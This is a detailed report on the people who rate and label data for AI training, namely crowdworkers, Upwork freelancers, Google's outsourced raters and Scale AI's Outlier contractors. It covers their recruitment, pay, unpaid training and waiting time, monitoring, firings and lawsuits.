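Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a much lighter selection process than OpenAI's. They assessed the roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers who had produced the most data, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They assumed that good writers would also be good judges of answers. They vetted the Upwork freelancers in a similar way, and largely let workers on both platforms decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful.

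Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time, when guessing would have produced 50 per cent. The workers had been told to use their own intuition, so the low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that they judged badly. Training on this kind of feedback still significantly improved the models' harmlessness and their ability to follow instructions, according to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper.

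Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage "very high-quality interactions" on Upwork than on Mechanical Turk, because they could pay by the hour. Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80 per cent of the data. Hourly pay may not have been the only cause of the difference in quality, because nobody ran a controlled comparison and people who choose hourly freelance work may differ from people who choose micro-tasks.

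Later in 2022, Anthropic found a way to use fewer human judgements. In *Constitutional AI*, people still compared answers for helpfulness, but a model guided by written principles compared them for harmlessness.

Anthropic still uses human raters, but its September 2026 system card, unlike the 2022 paper, does not name the platforms they come from, so outsiders cannot tell whether Upwork is one of them. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined documents from five AI companies and found that the documents generally explain how raters compare answers but give little detail on how the companies select and train them. Chalkidis argues that the missing information in recent documents raises serious questions about hidden labour.

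### When a client is better off with freelancers

Upwork suits a project with a few dozen raters, difficult judgements and instructions that are likely to change. Freelancers who work on the same project for weeks learn what the client wants and can ask when something is unclear. Hourly pay also gives them little reason to rush, as it does for Microsoft's managed judges. WebGPT's researchers rejected the usual advice to make labelling tasks quick and repeatable, because they saw no straightforward way to divide their task into much simpler parts.

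The arrangement works badly for a task that needs a minute from each of several hundred people. If a Basic client hired 300 freelancers to do one dollar's worth of work each, the contract charges would add at least $297 to the $300 for the work. Someone would also have to choose the 300 people, answer their questions and review their time or milestones. A vendor charges for this, but its fee may be lower than the salary of the engineer who would otherwise do it.

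Time tracking shows that a rater on an hourly contract was active, but not whether they read both answers carefully, so the client still needs repeated comparisons or gold questions.

### Vendors also recruit on Upwork

Some clients on Upwork hire freelancers to work on data that another company will use. Upwork's *Lean Company Grows by Depending on Flexible Specialists Worldwide* describes Linguistix Tank, a language company with five to ten employees that hires between 100 and 3,000 freelancers at a time for work that includes data validation. The company covers up to 70 languages, and for some of them 90 per cent of the freelancers remain available for later projects. Upwork's page for hiring AI raters carries a testimonial from Summa Linguae, another language company.

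Job posts sometimes suggest the same arrangement. In a sample of the 234 data annotation jobs that Upwork listed in June 2026, four offered $2,000 for transcribing and annotating audio in Swedish, German, Japanese and French. The four posts were worded almost identically, so one company was probably recruiting for a project in several languages. Another job in the sample paid a fixed $15.

Freelancers can also bring experience from vendors' platforms to Upwork. One doctor in Leeds advertises 18 months of data work at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, on Upwork. In August 2026, a client's Upwork job post, *AI Training Platform Specialist*, offered $10 to $20 an hour for an expert who already knew Outlier, Mercor or a similar platform. The client had joined Upwork that month and the post named no company or project, so applicants had little to help them tell whether it was genuine.

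Freelancers in *Scale AI scam*, a discussion on Upwork's forum, complained about a client who invited them to take long tests for AI training work. One said the test took three times as long as promised. The client had put money in escrow, but didn't reply for ten days and then asked for changes, which stopped Upwork from releasing the payment automatically. The freelancer said this happened twice.

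The thread's title names Scale AI, but moderators removed the client's name from the posts, and nobody has verified the accounts. The freelancer who started the thread believed the client never meant to pay anyone, but another reported being paid almost a month later, and a third said they got $5 without finishing the introductory tasks. Even if the problem was only slow administration, the complaints show a weakness in escrow, which keeps the money safe but lets the client delay its release. Fairwork did not award Upwork its point for payment in 2025.

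One of the freelancers had accepted because the client's record showed 15,021 hires and $13 million in payments. The average was about $865 per hire. A freelancer could tell from these totals that the client had paid many people, but not how many others had taken a test and received nothing.

### Upwork's AI business in 2025 and 2026

Upwork has put more effort into using AI for recruitment than into building a specialised service for data work. In July 2025 it turned its chatbot, Uma, into an agent that can interview applicants and review their proposals, according to Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global ToS* (2025). Uma also helps freelancers write those proposals. A practical test is therefore more valuable to a client looking for human judgement, who may be comparing applications written partly by the same software.

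In spring 2026 Upwork extended Uma's shortlisting to Basic clients and added automatic summaries of freelancers' past work. These features could speed up hiring a team of raters, but freelancers who paid to apply may get less attention from the client if Uma leaves them off the shortlist.

Freelancers' earnings on Upwork from AI data annotation and labelling for American clients rose by 154 per cent in 2025, according to the company's annual skills report, published in February 2026. Upwork did not publish the total, and a skill needed only $100,000 in earnings to qualify for the report's ranking, so the increase may be from a low base.

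Upwork's results for the third quarter of 2026 include a much larger figure for a different group, freelancers with AI skills. Clients spent $112 million on them, about 12 per cent of all spending on the platform. Upwork says these clients wanted help implementing AI and integrating it into their businesses, and it gives no separate figure for data work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours than other projects. Neither source offers much information about raters in particular.

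Upwork launched a public test of Upwork Now alongside the same quarterly results. The service connects clients or their AI agents to freelancers who are online and ready to start. A developer's software could in principle use it to request a human judgement immediately, which would be closer to what Mechanical Turk offered than to Upwork's usual process of posts and proposals. However, Upwork presents the service as access to experts and does not mention bulk rating.

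### Fiverr and a marketplace for AI trainers

On Fiverr, another freelance marketplace, sellers advertise a service and its starting price, and the client chooses an offer. Fiverr's *Data Labeling & Annotation* category has more than 1,000 results, with some sellers labelling images from $5. This is convenient for a client with a fixed set of images and clearly defined labels, but less suitable for researchers who expect to change the instructions every week, because they would have to renegotiate the package. Jobbers.io puts Fiverr's commission at 20 per cent of the seller's earnings, higher than Upwork's maximum.

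OpenTrain AI uses the Upwork model only for AI training. Clients post jobs to a network of 723,000 people, review applicants who have passed an initial screening, and have them work in the clients' own annotation software. OpenTrain charges 10 per cent plus $9.95 for each new contract, so the 100-hour project would cost a client $2,209.95, about $10 more than on Upwork's Business Plus plan.

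## Google's raters at Appen, TELUS and GlobalLogic: long-term work through outsourcing firms

Google leaves the choice of its raters to outsourcing firms, whereas a client on Upwork chooses them one by one. These firms hire people to rate Google's products for months or years, usually for an hourly wage. Appen, TELUS and GlobalLogic have all supplied raters to Google. Thousands of raters still help Google test and improve its search and AI results, according to *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026).

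### The work and the timer

Kirn Gill II rates Google's search results for TELUS. He compares the results that two versions of the search algorithm produce for the same query and ranks them by how well they meet the user's needs and by the quality of the pages. He describes the job in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study of American data workers by TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA). The union is a branch of the Communications Workers of America and organises staff and contractors at Google's parent company.

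Google's raters do a similar task to the crowd judges on Microsoft's UHRS, but those judges choose among HITApps and earn a fixed sum per item, whereas a Google rater works on one client's continuing programme. Raters apply the same written guidelines day after day, so a change in those guidelines can change the whole job. Until late 2024, for example, Google encouraged raters to skip specialised AI answers if they lacked the expertise to judge them, but it then told them to rate the parts they understood.

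Estimated task times can give raters a reason to rush even when they are paid by the hour. A TELUS worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the rating software timed each task and that pay covered only the estimated time, which would make the wage work much like a piece rate. The worker gave the example of a three-hour YouTube video with an estimate of five minutes. At $14 an hour, that task would pay about $1.17 however long it took, so a rater who spent ten minutes on it would earn $7 an hour, below the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

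Raters at GlobalLogic face similar pressure. One fact-checker, who worked there through a staffing agency, had five minutes for each task and felt like "a factory worker for knowledge".

### How GlobalLogic found its raters

GlobalLogic, an engineering company owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, began recruiting a team of "super raters" for Google's AI products in 2023. According to Goreja (2025), it looked for writers, teachers and people with advanced degrees. Ricardo Levario had just left a career in elementary schools when a recruiter looking for teachers messaged him on LinkedIn. He became one of the first 25 super raters, as Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*. By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week, and it brought in staffing agencies to find more.

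At least seven agencies, including Digitive and Cynet, now supply workers to GlobalLogic. The agency and GlobalLogic each take a share of what Google pays for the work. According to Fraizer, agency workers earn around two-thirds of what GlobalLogic's direct employees earn.

| Rater | Starting pay if GlobalLogic employs them | Two-thirds of that |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | $16 an hour | $10.67 |
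| Super rater, usually with a master's degree or doctorate | $20 an hour | $13.33 |

The last column is only an illustration, because agencies' rates vary. Agency workers also have fewer benefits. Those classed as temporary employees get no paid holidays, and those classed as contractors don't get sick pay either. Direct employment didn't offer much more at first. GlobalLogic classed Levario as temporary for a year, without paid time off.

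Super raters graded and rewrote chatbot answers and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. Google said in a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* that quality raters' feedback helps to measure its systems but does not "directly impact our algorithms or models". This is plausible for raters who compare two pages of search results, but harder to reconcile with Levario's account of writing training material, unless Google meant to exclude super raters.

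A degree did not always lead to specialist work. Fraizer reports that super raters were paid more than generalists but did the same kind of work. A data worker with a doctorate, whose employer is not named, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, but everyone did the same work except on one task. If this was typical of Google's projects, Google was paying for qualifications it hardly used.

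### Appen before and after Google

Pay for Appen's American raters of Google products rose in early 2023 from $10 an hour to as much as $14.50, after complaints and a campaign supported by the Alphabet Workers Union, according to Silva. By that summer, some of them were reviewing answers from Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes raters at Appen and Accenture, a consulting firm, who worked at high speed for as little as $14 an hour.

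On 20 January 2024, Google told Appen that it was ending their contract and that all projects would stop by 19 March. Appen said in its *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024) that it had no warning. Google had provided $82.8 million of Appen's 2023 revenue, or 30 per cent of the $273 million total reported in Business News Australia's *Appen shares slump 41 per cent after Google terminates $83m contract*.

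Appen's announcement also shows roughly how a vendor divides a client's money. Its gross margin on the Google work was 26 per cent, and Appen's *Update on cost management* (2024) defines gross margin as revenue less crowd expenses. Appen therefore spent about $61 million of the $82.8 million on the crowd and kept about $21.5 million for managers, offices, software and any profit.

To make up for the loss, Appen planned to save $13.5 million a year and close its offices in Toronto and Bellevue, near Seattle. Silva reports that Appen cut at least 100 direct employees. The number of raters who lost work is unknown, though PPC Land's *Appen faces $82.8 Million contract termination from Google* predicted thousands. Google said it was moving the work to "new suppliers" to improve efficiency. Raters could look for the same work with those suppliers, but they had no guarantee of getting it or of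 earning the same pay.

Google ended its contract with Appen about a year after the pay rise. The rise alone is a poor explanation, because it covered raters in the United States, while Google stopped every Appen project worldwide. The higher rate did not become the minimum across the programme. In 2025 Gill said that TELUS paid between $12 and $14 an hour, less than the best-paid Appen raters had won two years earlier.

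Appen survived, partly by finding customers in China. Its revenue fell by 14.2 per cent in 2024, mainly because Google left, according to its *FY24 results and FY25 outlook* (2025). Revenue was $230.8 million in 2025. Appen's *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026) attributes $102.9 million of that to the China division, which also covers Japan and Korea.

In the first half of 2026, that division's revenue overtook that of the rest of the company. Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026) show it rising by 80 per cent to $76.2 million, while revenue elsewhere fell by 27 per cent to $43.7 million. Appen blames the fall on lower volumes of "traditional work" and is seeking another $12 million in annual savings outside China, partly by using AI in its own operations. The company still made a net loss of $4.5 million, down from $19.3 million a year earlier.

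Appen now has different customers, but it still depends on a handful of them. The five largest provided 67.9 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 71.4 per cent a year earlier, according to Appen (2026).

Appen says it has more than a million contractors. According to its accounts, it spent $54.3 million on crowd services in those six months, an average of at most $54 per contractor. Since contractors on long projects would have earned far more than that, most of the million must have earned little or nothing.

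### GlobalLogic's firings and layoffs

In January 2025 GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters on Google projects. On 21 January, Levario and other union members sent colleagues a survey about pay and working conditions through the company's internal social channels. Two weeks later GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours. In a recorded meeting, a manager encouraged staff to keep sharing jokes and memes but said talk about "what's fair", money and days off was not appropriate to share with everyone.

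Levario complained to Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 a.m. on the Monday, and by one o'clock Levario had lost his job. He told Eidelson (2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*) that the company said he had violated the new policy. GlobalLogic later fired Michael Bailey, another super rater, after he shared a recording of his own disciplinary meeting in a private chat for union members. It also fired a third worker, who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties might affect their right to join the union.

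Union membership tripled after Levario's dismissal, but the workforce was shrinking. GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of people in the first months of 2025 and had about 1,400 raters by May. In August it cut more than 200 others, some of whom had only recently started, in at least two rounds. HR Grapevine (2025) quotes Andrew Lauzon, who had joined in March 2024 and learned by email that he had lost his job. When he asked why, the only reason he was given was a "ramp-down on the project".

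Workers said the August layoffs were part of an effort to silence protests over pay, and some feared they had trained the systems that would replace them. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the workers, according to Creative Collaboration's *Google contractor GlobalLogic laid off over 200 AI raters in August* (2025).

The evidence of retaliation is much stronger for the firings than for the layoffs. The ban followed the survey by two weeks, a manager was recorded discouraging talk about pay, and GlobalLogic fired Levario within hours of answering his complaint. American law protects employees who discuss their pay, whether or not they have a recognised union. The August cuts affected far more people and continued a decline that had begun months earlier, so a real drop in work could explain them. GlobalLogic could also have used the cuts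 to remove organisers, but the published accounts don't show that it chose people for that reason.

The union took the firings to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the right to organise. Its first charge, filed in February 2025, alleges retaliation and coercive rules. NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025) listed the case as open that December. A second case under the same name, filed in May 2025 over a discharge, was still open in April 2026. An individual filed another charge in December 2025, which NLRB's *Global Logic Inc* (2025) listed as open in November 2026. The agency can order a company to reinstate workers with back pay but cannot impose punitive damages.

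None of the three cases names Google as an employer. If the workers win, the rulings will bind GlobalLogic and perhaps Hitachi, and Google will remain free to end the contract.

### A survey by the union

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often TELUS, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

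| Employment status | Share of respondents | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week, which comes to $22,620 over a full year. Contractors earned almost as much per hour as full-time employees, but 56 per cent of contractors said vendors did not pay them for training, compared with 10 per cent of full-time employees. Just over half of all respondents said they were not paid for the tests they took to qualify for work.

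Waiting for tasks could also lower workers' effective hourly pay. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for this time. Someone working the median 29 hours a week at the median $15 an hour earns $435. Three unpaid hours of waiting would reduce their hourly pay to $13.59, and eight would reduce it to $11.76.

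Workers also lost income when they were suspended. About 31 per cent of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay. A former worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform waited three months to be reinstated, which happened only after a friendly manager stepped in. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged them and that nobody had checked the flag.

Some of the work is distressing. Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, helped train Google's AI to filter out violent and hateful material, including child sexual abuse. She told Fraizer she had declined to sign a waiver about the risks to her mental health and nobody followed up. In the survey, 70 per cent of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11 per cent believed they would lose their jobs if they refused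 to sign.

Many respondents nevertheless wanted to keep these jobs because they could work at home and choose their hours. About a third had a disability. One agency worker had left a job on a campus after catching Covid three times and could not risk going back. Other jobs that people could do from home may be scarce, which may help to explain why they accept such low pay.

These percentages describe the people who answered the survey, not American data workers in general. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then circulated it on social media and through worker networks. TechEquity and AWU-CWA stated on the form, titled *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, that the results would support organisations trying to "build worker power". Workers with complaints had more reason to spend ten minutes on it than those who were content.

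Some of the results also rest on very few people. Only 22 respondents had worked out their real hourly pay, and 16 of them (73 per cent) thought they had at some point earned less than the minimum wage. The study also gives the share of independent contractors as 19 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another.

The pay figures are more credible than the rates of dissatisfaction, because journalists separately found similar pay at Appen and GlobalLogic. The survey is also good evidence that unpaid waiting and testing happen at several vendors, but it can't show how common they are.

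### How much of this Google controls

Critics of outsourcing argue that companies like Google control raters' working conditions without employing them, partly because many vendors depend financially on one or a few large clients. TELUS has warned investors that losing major contracts is a serious risk. Google is less dependent on any one vendor. Shannon Wait, an organiser with the union, estimates that Google may use as many as 12,000 AI workers through seven to ten contractors.

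Silva puts a single client's share of a vendor's revenue at 14 to 48 per cent. Losing a client at the low end would give the vendor a bad year, while losing one at the high end could put it out of business. Appen lost a share between the two and survived, but only after closing offices and cutting staff. Revenue shares are also better evidence of whether a vendor can refuse a client's demands than of what the client demands.

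Google most clearly controls how much work there is and when it ends, and vendors pass the resulting pressure on to raters. One Digitive worker recalled a meeting at which the man in charge of Google's rating projects told staff to get their times down, because "we don't have this project yet". Google also says it audits suppliers' compliance with its code of conduct, so it has some way to find out how they treat workers.

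The vendors seem to have made other decisions themselves. GlobalLogic restricted its social channels, fired the organisers and used agencies that paid less. The published accounts contain no evidence that Google asked for any of this. Google's position that the vendors are the employers is therefore reasonable when a vendor fires a particular worker, but much less reasonable when a vendor lays workers off because Google decided to buy less work.

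Under American law, a company that shares control over a vendor's workers can be their joint employer, which means it must bargain with them if they form a union. In 2023 the Alphabet Workers Union argued that Google was a joint employer of a group of Accenture staff. Their jobs had included improving search and chatbot answers, according to The Star's *Google illegally cut contract staffers who worked on AI, US union alleges* (2023). The workers voted on union representation that autumn, and the union won.

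On 8 April 2026 the NLRB ruled that Google had broken the law by refusing to bargain with a group of writers, designers and related staff at Accenture (*Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC, as joint employers*, 2026). In NABET-CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*, the union called the ruling a victory for contractors across the industry. But the order does not cover GlobalLogic's raters, and Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) explains that it allows Google to challenge its joint-employer status in court.

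Google's defence in that case could also affect raters. The board had based its finding partly on the wage and benefit standards that Google set for Accenture's staff. Google replied that it had stopped setting them in July 2024 and that a critical reason for the finding no longer applied. The NLRB refused to reopen the question because Google had not raised the change before the board's November 2024 order. If a court accepts Google's argument, clients will have a legal reason to demand less of their vendors on pay.

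## Scale AI: a vendor that runs its own worker platforms

Scale AI, which supplied human judgements for NVIDIA's datasets, sells finished data to clients and runs the platforms where workers produce it. These workers are independent contractors, unlike the many Google raters whom GlobalLogic employed directly. Scale recruits them, sets their rates and decides who can see each task. The platforms operate under their own names, with Remotasks for simpler jobs such as marking objects in photographs and Outlier for training chatbots.

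### Remotasks, Outlier and the company behind them

Alexandr Wang founded Scale in 2016, and the company launched Outlier in 2023. According to *Remotasks get paid for online work*, on the review site SideHusl, Remotasks and Outlier largely merged in 2024, and Remotasks workers began getting tasks through Outlier. But Remotasks has kept a separate identity. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* lists both websites, and the company's 2026 reply to Silva referred to "Remotasks contributors".

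Remotasks' workers have included Kenyans and Filipinos. According to its *Community Guidelines*, the platform allocates work by onboarding status, equipment and location. On its home page in August 2026, Outlier advertised more than 900,000 "verified experts" in 52 countries and total payments of over $600 million, or about $670 each since the platform opened. Further down the page, Outlier claimed to have helped over 9,000,000 experts. That figure may be a typing error, but if it is correct, the average falls to about $67.

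Outlier's general manager, Xiaote Zhu, said in 2025 that "tens of thousands" of contributors had earned hundreds of millions of dollars in the previous year, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. If that is right, the great majority of the 900,000 probably earned little or nothing in that period.

A worker could easily have joined Outlier without learning who owned it. In the July 2024 version of Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), the "Who We Are" section named Smart Ecosystem, Inc. and a Philippine affiliate. Scale's policy lists Smart Ecosystem as an affiliate, but few applicants would think to compare the two documents. The connection is easier to find now. Outlier's home page describes it as "In Collaboration with Scale AI", which suggests a partnership, but its *Frequently asked questions* state that Scale operates the platform.

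Workers don't know which client ordered their work, so they can complain only to Scale about a task or a missing payment. Projects have code names such as Cabbage Patch, Jellyfish Rubrics and Laurelin Sun, and workers sign non-disclosure agreements. One language specialist told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier forbade workers from discussing who they suspected the client was. Reporters identified Google as a client from an internal document, and a California court case mentions Google, Meta and OpenAI.

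### From the advert to the first paid task

Some workers find Outlier through online adverts. John saw one in December 2024, when he was about to start a doctorate in literature. Others are referred by existing members, who can do this from their dashboards, or come through recruitment firms such as Terminal, which sends Outlier engineers. In August 2026 Outlier's home page offered up to $50 an hour for experts in fields including cardiology, mathematics and personal finance.

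Outlier estimates that general onboarding takes 30 to 90 minutes. Applicants need a CV, a LinkedIn profile, and an identity document and mobile phone from the country where they live. Corey, the engineer who built the onboarding system, said in an interview published by Outlier (2025) that software extracts an applicant's skills from the CV and compares them with the LinkedIn profile. It can also check technical skills through GitHub, where programmers share code, or academic skills through Google Scholar.

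The applicant then chooses which skills to prove in short video assessments. Corey recommended choosing no more than ten, and only skills the applicant could use that day. Terminal's *Outlier FAQs* advise engineers to set aside 20 minutes, because they must finish the assessments in one sitting. Persona, which also checks OneForma's applicants, verifies the applicant's identity, which can take a day or two.

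People who pass these checks are eligible for projects, but each project has its own onboarding, in which they read the guidelines and complete assessment tasks before starting the real work. Outlier promises on its home page that workers can "earn" as they "learn", but its FAQ describes three stages and mentions earning only in the third, after the assessments.

Workers' accounts suggest that Outlier often pays nothing for the earlier stages. John spent 12 unpaid hours on training in his first three months, including two hours preparing for a project that never started. People in Argentina, Germany, Portugal and the United States also told AlgorithmWatch that most of their training and meetings were unpaid. Some British adverts included a warning that "lower rates may apply" during onboarding, so practice may vary between projects.

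Unpaid preparation is a risk for workers because their average pay depends on how much paid work follows. If a project needs four hours of unpaid preparation and then provides 40 hours of work at $20 an hour, the worker averages $18.18 an hour. If it provides only four hours of work, the average falls to $10. Outlier tells workers the rate before they start a project, but it can't tell them for certain how much work there will be.

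### Getting tasks and keeping them

Outlier's software determines which projects a worker can see. Corey described a "performance snowball effect", in which early success improves a worker's ranking and leads to better projects. According to the FAQ, people can decline invitations without receiving fewer in future.

Being on a project doesn't guarantee any tasks. The most detailed description comes from *Surveillance at scale*, an October 2026 study of Outlier's European workers by the research group DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works, based on 35 interviews. Carrer (2026) summarises the study in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* for the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia. Outlier releases tasks in batches that many workers see at once, and whoever clicks first gets the task. When a batch runs out, workers don't know when the next one will come, and Outlier doesn't pay them for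 waiting.

Workers call a lack of available tasks an "empty queue". One in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that emails about new tasks sometimes arrived at around 1 a.m. and the tasks were gone by morning. An American student in Germany got work only once a week. Outlier advertises flexible hours, and workers can choose when to work, but they can miss tasks if they don't respond soon after the emails arrive.

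Once a worker accepts a task, a timer starts. On some projects the timer is software from Hubstaff, which makes tools for monitoring remote workers, and people have to pause it to use the toilet. The interviewees in the DiPLab study usually had about 20 minutes for a task. According to Carrer, Outlier halved their pay if they took longer. AlgorithmWatch's interviewees described a lower rate for the extra time and then, on some projects, no pay at all if they still hadn't finished when that time ran out.

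At $15 an hour, a 20-minute task pays $5. Someone who takes 25 minutes would get $2.50, or $6 an hour, if Outlier halved the whole payment. If it halved only the rate for the extra five minutes, the worker would get about $5.63, or $13.50 an hour. Either rule gives workers a reason to hurry, and halving the whole payment gives them a strong reason to submit a poor answer at 19 minutes.

Automated checks can make the deadline harder to meet. An American teacher with a doctorate spent two hours reworking a document, and the system flagged two problems before the time ran out. The teacher fixed one but couldn't work out how to clear the other flag, and stood to be paid nothing for the task.

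Outlier pays for accepted work every Tuesday, covering the week that ended the day before, through PayPal, Airtm or an American bank transfer. UHRS workers at Clickworker wait at least 39 days. But a worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier suspended their account and never paid the roughly $20 to $30 they had earned comparing chatbot answers. The worker received an email about a breach of policy, but no proper explanation. Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions about such complaints.

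### Identity checks and tracking

Scale has a reason to keep checking who is using an account. Outlier's pay rates vary by country, and AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in verified European accounts. A buyer in a country with low rates can earn European pay, but the client may then get answers from someone whose language skills or qualifications nobody has checked.

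On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale on behalf of Outlier workers, with the data protection authorities of Austria, France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026), the complaints allege that Outlier made workers go through repeated biometric checks and ignored their requests for copies of their data. They also allege that advertising trackers from companies including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran on workers' devices while they worked.

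Scale called the claims unfounded and inaccurate, and said that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent. No regulator had ruled by the end of October. The tracking claim is probably easier to test than most complaints about data work, because an investigator can record which companies a website sends data to. Consent is harder to judge, because workers who must accept the checks to receive any tasks have only a limited choice.

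### How much the work pays

John's rate was $15 an hour, a few cents above Britain's minimum wage at the time. He did 36 hours of paid work and 12 of unpaid training, so he earned at most $540 for 48 hours, or $11.25 an hour. Overtime and some other tasks paid less than the full rate, so he probably earned less.

Other Outlier workers told AlgorithmWatch what they estimated they earned after counting their unpaid hours. A language worker in Portugal made about $4 an hour, an American less than $5 and a worker in Germany $7, all below the local minimum wage. The DiPLab study gives average earnings of about €1,200 a month, some 30 per cent below the cost of living in the countries concerned. Most of its interviewees had degrees, and they remembered social media adverts promising up to $30 or $40 an hour.

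Neither investigation surveyed a random sample. AlgorithmWatch contacted more than 200 data workers and interviewed over 50 in depth, including some who worked for Outlier's competitors. People with grievances may have been more willing to talk, and the hourly estimates depend on workers' memories of how long they spent training and waiting. But interviewees in different countries described the same unpaid stages, and Outlier's own FAQ is consistent with their accounts.

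The complaints from the Philippines concern older kinds of data work. According to Silva, Filipinos who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale told the news site Equal Times in 2025 that they earned less than the legal minimum wage and had no health insurance or paid leave. Independent contractors usually have no right to such insurance or leave, so this complaint is partly about whether Scale should have classed the workers as contractors.

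In reply to Silva, Scale said that Remotasks contributors choose their own hours and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage. This is compatible with much of what workers describe if Scale counts only the time they spend on paid tasks. John's $15 meets the minimum wage, but his $11.25 does not. No one can check Scale's claim unless the company publishes how it measures hours.

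AlgorithmWatch found that some of Outlier's British adverts offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour for the work itself, even before counting unpaid time. This is harder to reconcile with the safeguards Scale described in its reply, although the reply was about Remotasks and the safeguards may not have covered Outlier. But in 2023 Scale told Forbes that it was committed to paying workers "a living wage", a higher standard than the minimum.

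### What changed after Meta's investment

In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale. AFP (2025) puts the price at $14 billion and Rijo at $14.8 billion, valuing the whole company at roughly $30 billion. Wang left to lead Meta's AI work. Meta had already been a client and a small investor. After the deal, its competitors were sending their data orders to a company that Meta almost half owned.

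Google soon left, and other clients followed. Google had reportedly provided $150 million of Scale's revenue, around a fifth of the total. A month later Scale cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. Outlier doesn't promise its contributors work, so it can stop giving them tasks without dismissing them, and the 500 don't include contributors who lost work this way.

Scale told Silva that it "remains an independent company" and that there was "no evidence linking the Meta investment to contributor earnings or opportunities". Silva counters that the sequence of events shows how quickly a change of ownership can lead to job losses. Her evidence is strong for staff, whom Scale cut straight after losing major clients, but weaker for workers on Outlier and Remotasks.

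They probably noticed a difference, because Google's orders required labour, and losing them would have left fewer tasks unless Scale found other work to replace them. But John was already waiting a long time between tasks in early 2025, before the deal, so Meta's investment can't explain every empty queue. Scale's statement that there is no evidence is weaker than a statement that hours and earnings held up. Scale could settle the matter by publishing the number of paid hours on each platform before and after June 2025.

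Late in 2026, Scale was still recruiting for Outlier and was also selling AI systems to governments. In May the US Department of War raised the most it can spend under its agreement with Scale from $100 million to $500 million. Mohamed's *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, a November article on Scale's website, describes how the company helps public agencies decide which parts of an AI system to build and which to buy. Government sales give Scale income that depends less on Meta's rivals.

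It is unclear which of those rivals still buy its data. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) names Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic as customers alongside Meta. According to Rijo, the legal complaints name only Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Google may be on the longer list because of work it ordered before it left.

### American lawsuits over classification and pay

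Contractors in California have a strong reason to challenge their status. State law generally treats workers as employees unless the company can show that it doesn't control how they work, that they do work outside its usual business, and that they run independent businesses. Scale might find the second condition especially hard to prove, because its contractors produce the data it sells.

Steve McKinney, a former Outlier contractor, sued Scale in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that the company had misclassified him, promised him $25 an hour and paid only part of it, and failed to pay for training and overtime. In January 2025 another annotator, from San Diego, sued over unpaid overtime and rest periods.

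Scale settled lawsuits over underpayment and misclassification, according to media reports that Combs cites in *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance, report says*. Settlements may bring the workers some money, but they leave the legal question open, so the next contractor has to argue it again. The US Department of Labor also investigated whether Scale had broken federal wage law, then dropped the inquiry.

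In a separate federal case filed in October 2024, the plaintiffs alleged that Scale, Outlier and the staffing company HireArt had dismissed more than 500 workers without the 60 days' notice that the law requires for large layoffs. The settlements Combs mentions were about pay and classification, so they may not cover this case.

Surge AI, the vendor that supplied most of the raters for OpenAI's WebGPT, faces a similar class action. Clarkson, the law firm behind it, had made comparable allegations against Scale in 2024. The suit alleges that Surge deliberately misclassified its annotators and required them to train "off the clock". If the workers were employees, Surge owed them wages for that training. Requiring the training would also suggest the kind of control an employer has. The case was still open in December 2025.

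Scale has tried to improve the reputation of contract work. A report it commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Economics, published in late 2025, found that data annotation in the United States supported "earning opportunities" for nearly 200,000 people, as well as 9,000 full-time jobs. At the time, the Labor Department was considering a change that would make it easier for companies to use contractors.

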